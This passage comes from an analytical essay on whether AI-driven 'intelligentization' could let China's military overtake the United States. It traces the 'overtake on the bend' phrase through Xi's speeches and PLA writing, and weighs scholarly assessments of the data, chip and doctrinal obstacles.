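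In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations repeated the 2020 formula on integrating mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and kept the 2027 goal. Like Xi in 2022, they called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. This is close to the change in equipment that Liu had forecast, but PLA writers such as Li Daguang had forecast it before him, and by 2025 armies had seen in Ukraine what cheap drones could do. The recommendations also called for the means to counter such forces, which Liu does not mention in the parts of his interview that Kania quotes.

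## Liu's claim that AI lets China overtake its rivals

Liu made the second of his two known statements on 22 October 2017, in remarks to the state broadcaster CCTV during the 19th Party Congress, four days after Xi delivered his report there. Liu said that intelligentization gave China a "rare strategic opportunity" to overtake on the bend (弯道超车). In driving, the leader has to slow down at a bend, and a driver who takes the corner better can get past. Liu was comparing the arrival of AI to such a bend.

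### Where the phrase came from

Liu had already used the phrase in March, and Xi's report did not contain it, so in October Liu was repeating himself rather than echoing Xi, despite the timing. English readers can easily miss this because Kania's November 2017 report translates the phrase as "change paradigms", though she printed the Chinese characters beside her translation and her endnotes trace the sentence to the interview of 7 March. Once Xi had ordered the PLA in his report to speed up military intelligentization, Liu could present his own argument about catching up as support for the order.

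Others had used the phrase before Liu. In another endnote, Kania cites a *PLA Daily* article of 30 June 2016, headlined with the question of how to overtake on the bend in defense science and technology. Xi had used the same words on 9 June 2014 in a speech to China's leading scientists and engineers, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院) includes in a collection of his remarks on science. Xi said that China's chance of coming from behind and overtaking on the bend depended mainly on real progress in innovation. He said that other countries have already written the rules in the established arenas of international competition, so China can take part only on their terms. A new technology opens a new arena, and a latecomer might have a chance there because it can help write the rules if it enters while others are still building the arena.

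"Rare opportunity" was a stock expression too. In September 2013 Xi told the Politburo that the coming technological revolution offered China a "rare major opportunity" (难得的重大机遇). *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) reprinted the passage on 18 October 2017, the day Xi opened the Congress. The *National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy Outline* (国家创新驱动发展战略纲要), which the Party and the government issued in May 2016, came closer still to Liu's argument. It states that China had a "rare historic opportunity" to catch up and leap ahead, but also faced a serious risk of falling further behind. The same paragraph mentions disruptive technologies and an accelerating military transformation, both of which Liu took up ten months later.

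The hope of skipping stages is older than any of these texts. In his report to the 16th Party Congress in November 2002, Jiang Zemin called for "leapfrog development" (跨越式发展) in the PLA, with mechanization and informatization carried out together. Since the 1990s the PLA had also worked on what it called "trump card" weapons (杀手锏), which target weak points in American forces. A missile that threatens an aircraft carrier is a typical example. Such weapons create problems for American forces but don't let China overtake them. Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA might be moving beyond this approach and starting to compete with the United States in innovation.

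At the Politburo session of 29 August 2014, Xi said that military innovation was the way to narrow the gap and achieve a new leap. According to the Academy's collection, he described a military revolution whose speed, breadth and depth the world had rarely seen since 1945. But he put informatization at its core and asked for theories, organization and equipment suited to informatized war. Liu made the same argument with AI in place of informatization. The change helped his case because the Americans had been practicing informatized war since 1991, while no country had yet organized its forces around AI.

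The National Defense University's 2017 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* describes the same "rare opportunity" for latecomer militaries. Citations of the book usually give only the year, so it may have come out before or after either of Liu's statements. Knowing the order would not do much to show whether one borrowed from the other, because Xi and the Party had been using nearly the same words since 2013 and could be the source for both.

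### How a latecomer might get ahead

In the passages foreign analysts quote, Liu does not explain why AI should favor the side that is behind. The reasoning has to come from Xi's speech and the wider literature.

The first part of the argument is that if AI changes what wins battles, the United States' existing strengths in carriers, stealth aircraft and crew training would be worth less. Kania gives the example of a drone swarm that saturates a carrier's defenses.

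A latecomer also has fewer old systems to maintain and fewer officers whose careers depend on keeping them. Koichiro Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, recalls the fall of France in 1940. The French had more and better tanks than the Germans but still used them to support infantry, as in the First World War. The Germans grouped theirs in armored divisions and broke through the Ardennes. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, does not mention that the Versailles treaty had forbidden Germany to own tanks, which strengthens the comparison because the German army had few old habits with tanks to unlearn.

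Finally, civilian companies and universities do much of the work on AI, so an army that lags in weapons can still draw on an advanced civilian sector. In 2017 China had reason to be confident in its own. Kania reported that Chinese researchers had been publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and that Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, a leading image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017. China ranked second in the world in AI patent applications, with 15,745 by late 2016. Liu knew this part of the argument best because of his work at the commission.

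### Does AI devalue the American lead?

Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI breaks with informatized war in the way Liu's argument requires. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) find that AI makes units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. They also find that it encourages forces to form networks without a fixed center, which are more flexible and harder to destroy, and that it speeds up the Boyd cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They conclude that war is moving toward informatized warfare with intelligent units, an improved form of the older kind of war.

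If they are right, the American lead keeps much of its value. Satellites, sensors and data links supply the information that AI systems work on, so the side with more of them gains more from the same software. Jia and Wang expect AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and help preserve a fragile balance among them, which is a different outcome from one power overtaking another.

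Part of their analysis does support Liu, because cheap unmanned units lower the cost of entering the competition. Their premise is also outdated, since they were writing two years before ChatGPT came out and described AI as essentially a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. A judgment about the AI of 2020 is a poor guide to how AI will affect war in the 2030s.

Even a real break in technology may not change who leads. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Germany built dreadnoughts quickly, but Britain built them faster and still had more in 1914. Xi seems to have understood the danger. In the same speech of June 2014, he compared competition in technology to short-track speed skating, in which "we" accelerate, the others accelerate too, and whoever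 can sustain the higher speed wins. In Liu's driving comparison, the car behind can overtake only if the leader takes the bend badly. The Pentagon had announced its own shift toward AI and autonomous systems in November 2014, nearly three years before Liu spoke to CCTV.

### What the PLA cannot skip

Having fewer old systems is an advantage only if the new ones do not depend on them, and AI depends heavily on informatization. Software that identifies enemy artillery from the air has to be trained on many pictures of artillery. An army has to collect those pictures with airborne sensors, send them over working data links, store them in a common format and label them. An army that skipped this work would have little to train the software on.

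The PLA's own history gives reason to doubt that it can skip stages of development. Jiang called for leapfrog development in 2002, but the government admitted in its 2019 white paper that the PLA still had not finished mechanization. The PLA became far stronger in those seventeen years, largely by building the modern ships, aircraft and networks it lacked, so it mostly went through the stages faster rather than skipping them. It also acquired expensive systems that it must maintain and defend, so the advantage of having little to protect shrinks as the PLA modernizes.

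Chinese specialists have written about these difficulties at length. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 through 2022, and focuses on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties 12. Most of the other 11 listed no author affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

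Bresnick found that these experts, like Liu, believed AI gave China a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States or surpass it. But many thought the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding the technology. They worried about securing networks against attack, keeping communications open in a major war, and building AI systems that people can trust. They also pointed to weaknesses in collecting, managing and analyzing military data, high-end sensors, technical standards, and testing and evaluation.

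These complaints do not all weaken Liu's claim equally. American forces also struggle with cyber security, jammed communications and unreliable software, so those problems slow both sides and need not widen the gap. Bresnick thinks data, sensors, standards and testing may be especially troublesome for the PLA. Liu had asked for unified standards in March 2017, and experts were still complaining about weak ones three to five years later. The published articles do not show whether the commission had failed or the task was slow.

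Many of the writers Bresnick studied had misgivings about AI systems that might kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a crisis. This finding corrects Kania's 2017 suggestion that the PLA might be more willing than the American military to take people out of decisions in order to gain speed. The writers also noted that an untrustworthy system may be less effective in combat. For instance, if officers have to check every recommendation before acting on it, they lose much of the speed that AI was meant to provide.

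Bresnick's method may exaggerate the doubts somewhat. Chinese authors can suffer for criticizing the PLA openly, so he treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it. That inference is often fair, but an engineer who calls for better sensors may only want funding for them. Censorship has the opposite effect, since the most critical articles may never have been published. Bresnick does not claim that these writers influence policy or know about the PLA's most secret work. Their articles do show that a substantial number of specialists, writing for one another, did not think China had already overtaken its rivals.

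The experts' concern about data also weakens the case for borrowing from civilian AI. Kania cited a forecast that China would hold 30% of the world's data by 2030, but she doubted that the PLA could easily gather and share data on its own forces and its likely enemies. Shopping and traffic records do little to train a system to recognize an American destroyer on radar. AI workers were scarce as well. LinkedIn counted 850,000 AI jobs in the United States in early 2017 and 50,000 in China. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because fewer Chinese workers use the site, but Chinese scientists were also warning of a shortage.

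### Is the PLA expecting too much of AI?

Takagi examined about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 of them discussed intelligentization. The most common subject was military decision-making, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons, with 27. Some writers expected AI first to advise commanders, then to draft whole operational plans, and eventually to dominate decisions from planning through combat.

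The title of Takagi's article suggests that he will convict the PLA of overestimating AI, but he finds that its writers are "deeply aware" of the dangers and limitations. They wrote that battlefield data arrives unlabeled, that enemies mix false data with true, and that methods which succeed in speech recognition or self-driving cars may fail in war. Several expected people to remain in control for the foreseeable future. Because Takagi's articles come from the year after ChatGPT appeared, they also show that the worry about data outlasted the older AI that Bresnick's authors had in mind. (Takagi is mistaken in writing that the 2017 Congress did not mention intelligentization, but this does not affect his reading of the 2023 articles.)

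He leaves open whether the PLA's bet on AI will succeed. As a warning, he cites the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. He contrasts Douhet with the German campaign of 1940, in which the Germans found a better way to combine machines that both sides had. On this reading, the PLA could overtake the United States without better AI if it worked out sooner how to fight with it.

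That is probably the best reply for Liu's side, and PLA writers make a version of it. Takagi quotes their maxim that "first-class armies design wars" and second-class armies respond to them. The reply also fits Liu's March forecast that AI will change organization and methods as well as equipment. But the historical support is weaker than it looks. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser has argued that the blitzkrieg of 1940 was largely improvised and that Germany had no finished theory of it beforehand. A new way of fighting also has to come from officers who are free to experiment, and Mayer, among others, doubts that the PLA's rigid hierarchy will allow this.

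China could also overtake its rivals in some areas and stay behind in others. Chai and Hsieh (2024), who both work at a defense research institute in Taiwan, make this case in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*. They see AI as a window of opportunity for China to narrow the generational gap and possibly find disruptive ways to fight. They do not expect China to reverse its lag in military AI soon, partly because of American restrictions on technology. But they think the PLA can make up some of the shortfall by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new tactics. This would be enough to threaten Taiwan, because a PLA that was behind the United States in most respects could still be ahead in the drones and missiles that matter within a few hundred kilometers of China's coast.

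Some of the writers Takagi discusses reply that critics judge AI by what it can do today. They argue that with enough data and large enough models, quantity turns into quality and new abilities appear. One recalls early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses left the streets full of manure until the car made the problem irrelevant. AI has improved a great deal since 2017, so their optimism about the technology was reasonable. But better AI helps every army that can use it, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think China will use it sooner or better than the United States.

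Liu could also answer that he spoke of an opportunity and promised no result. That reading is fair and fits the 2016 strategy outline, which paired the opportunity with the risk of falling further behind. But it makes his claim very hard to refute, because he could take success as a sign that the opportunity was real and explain failure by saying that China missed it. The claim would be testable if he had named a field and a date, such as parity in autonomous undersea vehicles by 2030, but his quoted remarks contain neither.

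### The gap now

Chinese specialists speak more confidently than they did in 2017. Guo Yuandan (2025), in *人工智能成北京香山论坛热点议题*, reported for *Global Times* from the September 2025 Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a meeting of officers and scholars from many countries, that Chinese military experts wanted the PLA to lead the development of military AI. Zhu Qichao, who had written on intelligentized warfare in *PLA Daily* before Liu's first interview, told the paper that the heavy use of drones in recent wars was changing the costs of fighting and how wars are won. Calling for the PLA to lead goes further than saying it can overtake its rivals, but *Global Times* is owned by the Party, and the experts were describing what the PLA should do.

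Outside analysts have found it hard to say how far the PLA has come, because they can count drones at a parade but cannot see how well the software works or whether the units that own them have learned to fight differently. Noon, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, could not tell whether China was close to a revolution in military affairs or was "merely stumbling along" behind approaches that the American military had tried since the Cold War.

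Chips are a more specific weakness. Kania reported in 2017 that China lagged in AI chips and was trying to develop its own. In 2025 Mayer still expected a shortage of advanced chips to hold the PLA back.

Such a shortage would matter more for some military tasks than for others. A drone that recognizes artillery can run a small program on a cheap chip, so the PLA could still build such drones in large numbers. Training the most capable general-purpose AI models takes far more computing power, and a headquarters would want those models for drafting and comparing operational plans. China's chances of overtaking its rivals therefore look better in cheap unmanned weapons than in AI for command.
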